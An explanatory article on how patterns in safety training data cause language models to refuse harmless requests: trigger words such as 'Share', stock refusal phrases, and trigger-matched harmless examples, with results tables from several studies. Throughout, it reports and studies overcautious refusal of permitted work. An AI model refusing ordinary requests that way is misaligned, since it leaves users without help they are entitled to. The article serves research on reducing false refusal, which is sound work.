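# Tracing a Model's Safety Behavior to the Structure in Its Training Data

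## What a safety behavior can rest on, and how to test it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. As part of this training, the model learns to refuse to help with serious harm, to admit ignorance and to answer honestly. These trained tendencies are called safety behaviors. Developers usually check them by giving the model a few hundred harmful requests and counting how many it refuses.

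We can't tell from a high count what the refusals depend on. A harmful request in a training set has a harmful purpose, but it may also be short, mention a weapon or open with a stock phrase. A model can learn to refuse based on any of these properties. If it learns the wrong one, it will refuse harmless requests that share the property, an error called false refusal, and it may answer harmful requests that lack it.

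### A rule about intent and a rule about a word

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and 100 harmless ones, each paired with a helpful answer. By accident, 95 of the harmful requests open with the word "Outline" and none of the harmless ones do. A model that refuses whenever the intent is harmful fits all 200 examples, but a model that refuses whenever the request opens with "Outline" still fits 195. On 1,000 new requests collected in the same way, the second model would make about 25 errors, few enough that they could be mistaken for labeling or grading mistakes.

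To tell the rules apart, the developer needs a test set in which intent and opening word vary independently, for example with 50 requests in each of the four combinations.

| | Harmful, "Outline" | Harmful, other opening | Harmless, "Outline" | Harmless, other opening | Fit to training data | Score on balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training requests | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 | | |
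| Rule: harmful intent | refuse | refuse | answer | answer | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Rule: the word "Outline" | refuse | answer | refuse | answer | 195 of 200 | 50% |
| Rule: either one | refuse | refuse | refuse | answer | 200 of 200 | 75% |

The model in the last row, which refuses on either ground, fits the training data perfectly. The data contain no harmless requests that open with "Outline", so training never penalizes the model for refusing them. Even a perfect score on data of the same kind would not show that a model relies on intent alone.

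Real models seldom follow one rule completely. Suppose a model refuses 98, 70, 40 and 2 percent of the requests in the four columns, from left to right. Changing the intent while keeping the word changes the refusal rate by 58 or 68 points, compared with 28 or 38 points for changing the word while keeping the intent. The model's refusals therefore depend more on intent, but still depend substantially on the word.

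Researchers already build tests this way. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, calls pairing harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones the established way to measure false refusal, and names two benchmarks that do this, XSTest and OR-Bench. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes harmless requests with a dangerous-looking cue, such as "shoot" in a question about competitive games and "morphine" in academic chemistry. It also includes pairs of requests that name the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other for a piece of advocacy. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for biology, with 47 sets of three research prompts that share a framing and differ only in their level of risk.

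### Shortcuts, supporting structure and depth

The word rule is a shortcut, meaning that it uses a feature that went with the right answer in training but has no connection to what makes the answer right. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have solved the original task, so testing on pictures of the original kind could not have shown which one the network used.

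Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to refusal in *DeShortcut-Align*. They separate a request's intent from features that accompany refusal in safety data but don't make a request harmful, such as the word "exploit" or the formatting markers that wrap a conversation. When they trained a reasoning model for safety with reinforcement learning, false refusals kept rising between roughly the 40th and 100th steps, even though the reward was already near its maximum. They think the model learned to use formatting first and sensitive words next, which left too little error to teach it to use intent. The curves are consistent with that explanation, but also with others.

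A shortcut is a rule inside the model. A behavior's supporting structure is the pattern in the training data that the behavior depends on, so changing the pattern changes the behavior. If a model follows the word rule, the supporting structure is the pairing of "Outline" with refusals. If it follows intent, the supporting structure is the contrast between harmful and harmless purposes across the 200 requests.

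Superficial and deep support are the ends of a scale, with many cues between a single word and the user's purpose. For example, a model might refuse anything to do with poisons. This cue is broad and depends on meaning rather than any particular word, but it is still the wrong one, because the model will turn away a toxicologist or a worried parent. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) allows for such cues by rewording each trigger at three distances from the original, the furthest of which drops objects and events and keeps only the general purpose.

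Three signs help to place a behavior on that scale. The first is that it persists when the request is reworded. Current models still depend partly on vocabulary. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, replaced one content word with a synonym in harmless OR-Bench requests that a model had refused. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. In one model, adding a strongly charged word to the end of harmless requests that it almost never refused raised refusal by 37 points more than adding a neutral word did. Nearly all of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request, so the effect looks as much like a misreading of the request as a blind reaction to a word.

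A behavior that rests on a cue as broad as "anything about poisons" would pass the rewording test. The second mark is therefore that the behavior follows intent when cue and intent conflict. The two middle columns of the table test for this. The third mark is that changing the training data about intent changes the behavior to match. Suppose a developer retrains the model on examples in which people locked out of their own homes receive help. If the behavior rests on intent, the model should then refuse such people less often, however they phrase the request, and refuse burglars as often as before. If its refusals change only for requests worded like the new examples, the model has learned another cue.

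### The stages of training

The structure that supports a behavior can enter at any stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released that family of models together with its data and intermediate versions. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from general sources. Mid-training continues in the same way on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The term "mid-training" has no fixed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically smaller than the first and larger than the second. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang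 and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning and the handling of long documents to its usual aims. Olmo 3's mid-training data also contained instructions and worked reasoning, so its training included examples of an assistant at work before the stage that trained it to be an assistant.

The result is a base model, which continues text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers to prompts, refusals among them. Preference training then works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

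$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the accepted answer and y⁻ the rejected one; π is the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy from before the stage began, σ the logistic function and β a setting for how far the model may move from the copy. The first term inside the brackets measures how much likelier the accepted answer has become since the start, the second does the same for the rejected answer, and training widens the gap. Any feature that regularly separates accepted from rejected answers can help to widen it, whether or not the people who chose the answers cared about that feature. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

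Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) runs the later stages of training with fewer computing resources. It freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction can be the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This lets researchers retrain a model many times on edited data, though full training on the same data might produce different results.

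How much each training stage appears to contribute to safety depends partly on how safety is measured. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of them, and the version after SFT to 3.0 percent. The rate rose again with DPO, and was 3.9 percent for the finished Instruct model. SFT made the largest difference, but the stages differ in both data and objective, so the results show when the behavior changed but not which examples changed it. The 61 percent of base-model answers that counted as safe were also not all refusals, because the measure counts useless answers as safe.

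### Taught or merely elicited

A behavior that appears after fine-tuning may be new to the model, or the base model may already have had it in some form that ordinary prompts did not bring out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case teaching and the second elicitation. Teaching adds predictive structure that the model lacked, while elicitation brings out structure it already had and may need very little data. Before fine-tuning, the two cases can look identical because a latent ability and an absent one produce the same score.

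We cannot tell from the name of the training method whether it elicited an existing behavior or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows why with a formula for reward training that penalizes departures from the base model. The best achievable model gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a base model refuses some request 1 time in 100, refusal becomes the more common response once its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of 99, about 4.6. This can look like a new behavior appearing suddenly, even though training only made an existing one more likely. If the base model in practice never refuses, there is almost no probability to multiply, and the behavior has to come from new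 information, which SFT examples can supply as well as any other source.

The strongest general claim for elicitation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only selects a format for talking to users. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), supporters cite models that adapt after a few examples or with only a well-designed prompt, while critics cite tasks on which performance levels off only after extensive post-training.

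Studies disagree on whether base models refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning. A 2024 LessWrong post, *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, reported that three base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. Commenters pointed out that pretraining data by then often contained chatbot output or had gone through safety filters. But one of the three, LLaMA 1, was trained on text older than ChatGPT and still refused about half the time, though more bluntly than its chat version. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found almost no refusal in the base models it tested and reliable refusal after instruction tuning. The studies used different models and prompts, so both may be right, and each model needs to be tested separately. This matters for tracing because the fine-tuning examples that elicit a behavior may have little effect on which requests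 trigger it. The structure that determines those triggers may be in the pretraining text.

### What equal scores can hide

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI alignment, argues that standard testing cannot by itself give assurance of safety. Its argument is that nearly all alignment methods work by shaping the training data. The data shape the computations that form inside the model, and those computations determine what it does in new situations. But the data do not fully determine the computations, so two networks can perform equally well in training, compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

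They add a reason to expect trouble even when the intended solution fits the data best. In Bayesian statistics, a simple solution that fits slightly worse can be more probable than a complex one that fits better when data are scarce. Let *a* be the complex solution's advantage in fit per example and *c* its extra complexity, measured on a scale from singular learning theory. Leaving out smaller terms, the simple solution is more probable while n/log n is below *c*/*a*, where n is the number of examples. With *a* at 0.01 and *c* at 10, that holds up to about 9,100 examples. In the "Outline" data, only five requests in 200 count against the word rule, so *a* is small. If all 100 harmful requests had opened with the word, *a* would be zero and no amount of such data would favor intent. The theorem applies to Bayesian inference, not to the gradient-based training of real networks, although the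 authors cite small transformers that settled near a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the last stage of pretraining affects how well refusal survives later training. They made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining: two kinds of web text, writing about norms, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. All six copies then received the same SFT, after which they scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. After identical preference training for helpfulness, the copy that had ended on ordinary web text lost 32.2 points of refusal, averaged over three benchmarks, while the copy that had ended on safety text lost 24.0. Safety text gave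 much less protection when web text followed it. The effect nearly disappeared when the final window made up only about 0.01 percent of prior training, so it may be slight in a large commercial model. The copy that kept more of its refusals also refused more harmless requests.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering but needed thermodynamics once pressures rose. The second is that networks are too complicated to understand, and they respond by pointing to recent success in finding interpretable components inside large models. The first reply is an analogy and will mainly persuade people who are already worried. Their central argument is very strong against tests that resemble the training data but weaker against tests designed like those in the table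 above, which can distinguish rules that training scores cannot. Even so, a tester can vary only the features they think of, and twenty yes-or-no features already make more than a million combinations.

### Three kinds of method

Data attribution narrows the search by scoring training examples on how much they contribute to a chosen behavior. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames this as a counterfactual question: how would the model's prediction change if someone altered or removed this example? An exact answer would require retraining the model once for every example, so most methods estimate it, often with influence functions, which calculate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two usual checks: whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets,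 and whether they rank known sources of a fact first. Results have been mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) lists studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on large networks, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the estimates can match the real effects of reweighting or filtering data only weakly, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture. Even perfect scores would not fully explain a behavior. If a model refuses a harmless request that opens with "Outline", an ideal method would point to the 95 harmful requests with that opening. Those requests share both the word and the intent, and the method scores whole examples, so both remain candidate causes of the refusal.

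Researchers can test what a behavior depends on by retraining with counterfactual data. They edit the training set in one respect, train a new model on it and compare the two models. Here that would mean varying the openings of the 95 requests while leaving their content alone. If the false refusals disappear, they depended on the opening word. Lu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by editing the last stretch of pretraining. The method gives the most direct evidence of cause, but deleting examples also shrinks the data set, so a fair control deletes the same number at random. Repeated runs are also needed to show that the difference exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. A null result is hard to interpret, because if either of two cues is enough to produce the behavior, removing one changes nothing. A positive result applies only to the model, training stage and edit that the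 researcher tried.

Mechanism grouping sorts examples by the internal computation they engage, whatever their wording or topic. Researchers identify that computation with tools such as probes (directions in the model's internal activity that track a concept), sparse autoencoder features (separate components of that activity) or susceptibilities (measures of how a part of the model responds to small changes in the data). Zhang and colleagues appended 24 alarming words, each matched with a neutral one, to 96 prompts and recorded the model's internal state just before it began to reply. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift in that state pointed in nearly the same direction, so words with different meanings belong together by mechanism. At the position of the word itself, however, most of the shift was specific to that word. Whether two cases share a mechanism can thus depend on where in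 the model one looks, and a shared last step may only mean that different computations lead to the same kind of reply. Grouping also does not reveal which training data built the mechanism or whether the mechanism tracks intent. A researcher has to go back to the data to answer the first question, and test requests in which cue and intent conflict to answer the second.

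## Refusals triggered by harmless words in a request

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Someone who asks how to cheat an insurer with a false burglary report mentions an insurer, a report and a burglary, all of which also come up in ordinary questions. Safety training attaches a refusal to the whole request without indicating which part called for it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues define a refusal trigger as a cue in the wording of the training data that elicits refusal, and argue that false refusals arise because harmless cues become triggers along with the harmful ones.

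### What a model refuses once the harm is gone

To isolate the harmless triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. Suppose someone asks how to open a colleague's locked filing cabinet and steal the personnel records inside. With the theft removed, the question is only how to open a locked filing cabinet, which anyone who has lost a key might ask. If the model still refuses, the remaining words are enough to trigger the refusal. This inference requires GPT-4o to remove all of the harmful content and nothing else, and they acknowledge that it can miss subtle harmful intent or strip out useful context.

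They also had GPT-4o reword the stripped requests at three distances. At the nearest, it could change the words but had to keep every object, event and action, so the question would still be about getting into a locked filing cabinet. At the middle distance, it could drop one of these, perhaps the lock. At the furthest, it could drop any number of them, which might leave a question about organizing an office.

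Before safety training, the model refused 3.6 percent of the stripped requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. That result means little by itself, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its data by refusing everything. Developers normally mix in general harmless examples, so training on both is a fairer test. The model trained on both still refused 71 percent of the stripped requests, and it refused even the loosest rewordings 45 percent of the time.

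Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at its layers as it processes a request. They found that the model was more likely to refuse a harmless request when the request's hidden state was closer to that of a trigger. This fits their account, but the hidden states may be alike only because they already reflect a coming refusal, whatever prompted it.

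A measure used by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, is less open to this objection, because it concerns how training on one request changes the response to another. The change is roughly proportional to

$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

where x is the request in training, x′ the other request, θ the model's weights and z the scores that the model gives to each possible first token of its answer. K is large when the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way, and training the model to refuse one then makes it likelier to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues took 25 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones that look alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. K between the two groups was high and hardly moved during safety training. They conclude that the similarity dates from pretraining. If so, pretraining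 largely determines how far a refusal learned in fine-tuning spreads.

### Harmless examples matched to the triggers

If harmless triggers cause false refusals, then harmless training examples that contain the same triggers should prevent them. The supervised fine-tuning in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_i \ell(x_i^{\text{harmful}},\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_j^{\text{harmless}},\text{answer})$$

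where ℓ measures how badly the model predicts the desired response and α sets the balance between the two sums. Only the second sum penalizes refusal, and only on the requests it contains. If those requests are about recipes and grammar, the model can refuse every question about filing cabinets at no cost. The "Outline" data had the same gap.

Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers. The table gives the results, in percentages, for two of their models, one from Meta's Llama 2 family and one from its Llama 3 family. They fine-tuned the first to refuse even after a compliant opening and trained the second with reinforcement learning.

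| | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, general data | Llama 2, matched data | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, general data | Llama 3, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: Koala (ordinary dialogue) | 7.8 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Refused: GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 0.2 | 51.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused: SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.3 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Refused: JailbreakBench, harmless half | 56 | 92 | 39 | 10 | 67 | 18 |
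| Refused: OR-Bench, hard harmless requests | 4.9 | 99.9 | 55.3 | 16.8 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Complied: SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 47.6 | 18.2 | 25.1 | 85.7 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

The matched data cut Llama 2's refusals on Koala by almost two thirds and nearly eliminated them on GSM-8K, with about a hundredth as many harmless examples as the general data. However, both models also complied with more harmful requests than after training on general data. The matched data may have taught them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or may only have made them less likely to refuse any request. If a model already rates most harmful requests as more likely to be harmful than most harmless ones, raising its threshold for refusing will remove many false refusals and lose a few correct ones. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models that refuse harmful requests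 equally often.

Xue and colleagues write that false refusals fell below the level before safety training, but in their table the rate is still higher than that level in seven of the ten comparisons, lower in two and equal in one. They counted refusals by searching for keywords, which can miss a polite evasion and can count a helpful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal.

Trigger words do not easily explain the largest improvement, which was on school mathematics. Xue and colleagues point out that "drop", "inject" and "execute" are ordinary technical terms in SQL, the database language, but sound dangerous elsewhere. School mathematics has no such vocabulary, but after training on general data Llama 2 refused half of the mathematics requests, compared with a tenth of the SQL requests. Perhaps it had learned to answer requests that resembled its general instructions and to refuse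 much of the rest. Llama 3 refused no mathematics requests after training on either kind of data, so the effect in Llama 2 is not general.

The match also has to be close. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the looser rewordings, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1 percent to 54.6 percent at the middle distance and 60.3 percent at the furthest. Compliance with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0 percent to 3.5 and 4.2 percent, respectively. Letting GPT-4o drop a single object, event or action from each example removed most of the benefit.

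Harmless training examples don't reduce these refusals if they match the harmful ones on the wrong property. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied the outer form of training requests, for instance by presenting them as translation tasks. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, trained only on harmful examples, refused 65.6 percent of the hard harmless requests in OR-Bench. The rate rose to 72.7 percent when the researchers added plain harmless examples, and to 76.0 percent when they gave the harmless examples the same outer forms as the harmful ones. OR-Bench requests look dangerous because of their content, so a model that has learned to disregard form has no more reason to answer them.

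Lu and colleagues added harmless but alarming-looking requests from XSTest, which they had not derived from the harmful training examples, to 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then answered 74 percent of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, up from 66 percent without the addition, even though the test overlapped with the training data. XSTest has about as many harmless requests as Xue and colleagues' matched set, but here they made up only about 1 percent of the training examples. This dilution may explain the weaker result, as may the looser match between the harmless and harmful requests.

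They got a much larger effect by intervening before safety training. They trained the model to give harmful requests and harmless but alarming-looking ones more distinct hidden states, which also lowered K between them. The Qwen model then answered 93 percent of the XSTest requests and 71 percent of those from OR-Bench, up from 34 percent. Its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95 to 94 percent. The OR-Bench figure is more persuasive because the extra training stage also used the XSTest requests. It supports their claim that refusal spreads along similarities that were in the model before safety training.

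### The first word of a question

In some data sets, the trigger can be a single word. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It counted the opening words of the questions in VLGuard, a widely used set of images and questions for safety training. "What" appeared in over 80 percent of the harmless questions, and "Share" appeared only in harmful ones. Neither word has anything to do with harm, so VLGuard is a real example of the pattern in the invented "Outline" data.

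Researchers rewrote harmless questions to begin with "Share", as in "Share the drink type in the image". Before safety training, LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, refused 0.36 percent of the questions in either wording. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that included the safety dataset VLGuard, it refused 4.48 percent of the original questions and 91.76 percent of the rewritten ones. A version with 13 billion parameters behaved almost identically, and blurring or recoloring the images made little difference. Because "Share" did not change the original model's refusal rate, the sensitivity must have come from the fine-tuning. The same correlation between wording and refusal also makes the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

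Rewriting "What is the drink?" as "Share the drink type" introduces the word "Share" and also turns a question into an instruction. Chen and colleagues partly address this by replacing "Share" with a blank token, which lowered the probability of refusal and, in the drink example, restored a normal answer. But the blank also removes the verb that makes the sentence an instruction. Rewriting the same questions to begin with "Name" or "Describe" would show whether the model reacts to "Share" in particular or to instructions in general.

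A second data set, SPA-VL, gives better evidence that the training data determine the trigger. It consists of preference pairs, and a LLaVA model trained on it with reinforcement learning refused about 39 percent of its harmless test questions. When Chen and colleagues rewrote these questions to begin with "What", the model refused nearly 79 percent, even though "What" is associated with answers in VLGuard. However, their explanation is less convincing for SPA-VL. "What" is the most common opening in the whole data set, before both accepted refusals and substantive answers, so it does not separate harmful questions from harmless ones as "Share" does in VLGuard.

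### Taking the refusals out of training

The direct test of the VLGuard finding would be to rewrite the data so that each opening word is equally common in harmful and harmless questions, and then retrain. Chen and colleagues instead removed the refusals and used machine unlearning, a family of methods that train a model to remove the influence of chosen material. If no training example pairs a harmful question with a refusal, the model can't learn from those examples to associate "Share" with refusing.

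They adapted two methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,v\rVert^2$$

over the harmful material, where M is the model's activity at a middle layer, v a random vector and c a scaling constant. This replaces the model's internal representation of harmful material with noise. Negative preference optimization (NPO) resembles DPO with the accepted answer left out, so that training only pushes the model away from the harmful material. In both cases Chen and colleagues also trained on ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

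| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, opening with "Share" | Harmful questions refused | Harmful questions given irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.48% | 91.76% | 99.77% | 0% |
| NPO | 2.51% | 11.69% | 51.09% | 46.42% |
| RMU | 1.25% | 7.56% | 4.75% | 93.96% |

The sensitivity to "Share" almost disappeared, while accuracy on four standard tests of visual question answering fell by about one point. But the last two columns make the RMU result less impressive. The RMU model refused only 4.75 percent of harmful questions, so it would seldom refuse harmless ones, whatever word they began with. It stayed safe mainly by giving irrelevant answers, and since Chen and colleagues counted only refusals on the rewritten harmless questions, an irrelevant answer there would have counted as a success.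 The NPO result is more informative because that model still refused half of the harmful questions, yet changing the opening word raised its refusals of harmless ones by only 9 points, compared with 87 points after supervised fine-tuning.

Unlearning removes the association between refusal and a request's opening word by removing all of the training signal for refusal, so it doesn't make refusal depend on intent. A developer who wants the model to decline harmful requests and explain why would have to add that signal back with better-balanced data.

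### A word, a topic or a resemblance

The VLGuard trigger is very superficial. Changing the start of the question while keeping its subject raised the refusal rate from under 5 percent to over 90 percent. The triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* are broader. The model refused 45 percent of requests that differed from the originals in exact wording and in some of their content, so it was not reacting only to particular words.

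The model has not necessarily over-generalized from a harmful act to its whole topic, because the stripped requests may share the harmful requests' length, tone and sentence pattern as well as their subject. The matched examples differ from the general ones in all of these respects at once, so the experiment shows that harmless data must resemble the harmful data, but not which resemblance matters. The wording of the training answers may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found fewer false refusals when those answers gave only reasons and no refusal statement.

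Evidence from other models also suggests that the trigger is something between a word and a topic. When Zhang and colleagues swapped a single word for a synonym, much of the refusal of harmless requests remained. They also ranked 71,583 words by how far each one, when added to the end of a request, moved a Qwen model's internal state toward refusal. The effect of a word depended heavily on the request around it. The ranking from harmless requests that the model tended to refuse had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking from requests that it almost always answered, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile in the first to the 70th in the second. A fixed list of forbidden words would have given about the same ranking for both.

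The rankings also differed between models, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.81, although 60 words were in the top 1 percent for all eight. One would expect such differences if each developer's data created its own triggers. The shared words could come from pretraining or from similar safety data, and Zhang and colleagues note that none of their experiments show that safety training created the sensitivity. Showing this would require comparing models before and after safety training, which Chen and colleagues did for only two sizes of one model.

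A researcher can search a finished model for trigger words without access to its training data. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) does this with SHAP, a method that scores how much each token of a request contributed to the output, and checks the scores against words that annotators marked as sensitive. This kind of search is well suited to single-word triggers like "Share", but less so to topics or sentence patterns, which many words convey together.

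Testing whether the words or the topic trigger the refusals would take two more sets of harmless training examples. For the filing-cabinet request, one set would discuss locked cabinets without the original words or sentence patterns, and the other would use the original words in requests about something else, such as a museum cabinet or a canal lock. The topic would be the trigger if false refusals about filing cabinets fell only after training on the first set, and the words would be the trigger if they fell only after training on the second.

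## Refusals shaped by stock phrases in the training answers

The requests in a safety dataset vary widely, but the answers are much alike. Questions about how to counterfeit money and how to stalk a neighbor both get some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim kept the requests fixed, including any cues that act as refusal triggers, and edited only the answers to test whether the stock phrase itself contributes to false refusals.

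### Same requests, different answers

They divided each refusal into a refusal statement and a rationale. The statement is the short formula that declines the request, and the rationale explains what is wrong with the request, for example that counterfeiting is a crime with severe penalties. In the public dataset they used, 1,922 of the 2,163 answers open with a refusal statement followed by a rationale. They had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite a sample of these answers in that form and then produce several edited versions of each.

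One set of edits moved the statement to the middle or the end of the answer. Another kept only the statement or only the rationale. A third set removed the statement and made the rationale either specific or generic. Specific rationales named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), while generic ones used a phrase such as "this kind of behavior" instead.

Each training set contained 256 safety requests, all with the same version of the answers, and 1,024 general examples. Kim and Kim used these sets to fine-tune base models from four families, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, with a memory-saving form of LoRA. Because these were base models, the developers' own refusal training did not affect the comparison. The table shows the percentage of requests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model complied with. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests that look alarming,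 and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful ones.

| Safety answers in training | XSTest-Safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement in the middle | 58 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement at the end | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Generic rationale only | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
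| Request-specific rationale only | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

With answers in the usual form, the model helped with only 39 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest-Safe. Removing the opening statement raised this to 71 percent, and naming the requested act raised it to 80 percent. Moving the statement to the end gave about two thirds of the gain from removing it, even though the answer still contained nearly the same words. In the other three models, and in four more with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, rationales alone also led to fewer false refusals than either kind of answer with an opening statement.

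Removing the statement probably reduced safety, but only slightly. When Kim and Kim removed it, compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2 to 6 percent, or from 0 to 2 percent with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The difference was larger in a version of the experiment with 512 safety examples, where the Mistral model complied with 12 percent of MaliciousInstruct after training on rationales alone, compared with 3 percent when the answers also had statements.

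As with the trigger-matched data, the edit may only have made the model refuse less often in general. AdvBench is a weak test of this because every version refused nearly all of its requests. A difference could show up more easily on four benchmarks that include disguised or adversarial requests. On these, Llama complied with an average of 20 percent of harmful requests after training on rationales alone and 21 percent after training on statements and rationales. Mistral's figures were 15 and 16 percent. The edit therefore seems to have made refusals more accurate as well as rarer. However, Meta's own assistant version of Llama complied with 85 percent of XSTest-Safe and 7 percent of AdvBench, so a developer's full training can reduce false refusals further without this edit.

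### What an identical answer rewards

Kim and Kim propose that a stock phrase encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of an answer from the request and the tokens before it. After "I'm sorry, but I", the model can predict the rest of the phrase without the request. The request matters mainly at the first token, where the model must predict either an apology or an ordinary answer. With 256 safety answers among 1,280, this choice carries at most 0.72 bits of information per example, less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The model could predict it from the intent of the request, but also from the word "kill", a threatening tone or anything else that separates the two groups.

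The model, by contrast, has to use what the request is about to predict "Counterfeiting money is illegal", but it may still ignore the intent. For example, it could learn to repeat the main verb of any alarming-sounding request and call the act illegal, so it would also warn users that killing a Python process is illegal. The proposal is only that specific rationales make it harder for the model to predict the answer from crude cues alone.

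K, the measure of similarity between requests that Lu and colleagues used, is one part of a formula that suggests a related explanation. To a first approximation, a training step on request x with answer y changes the log-probabilities of the first answer token for another request x′ by

$$-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

where η is the step size and A converts changes in the model's scores into changes in log-probability. G is the error on the training example, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus 1 for the correct token. If all 256 safety answers begin with the same token, every step pushes that token up, and the pushes accumulate on any request that has a high K with the harmful ones. If the answers begin with different words, the pushes go to different tokens. Under this explanation, the apology can spread to harmless requests without the model picking out a cue at all.

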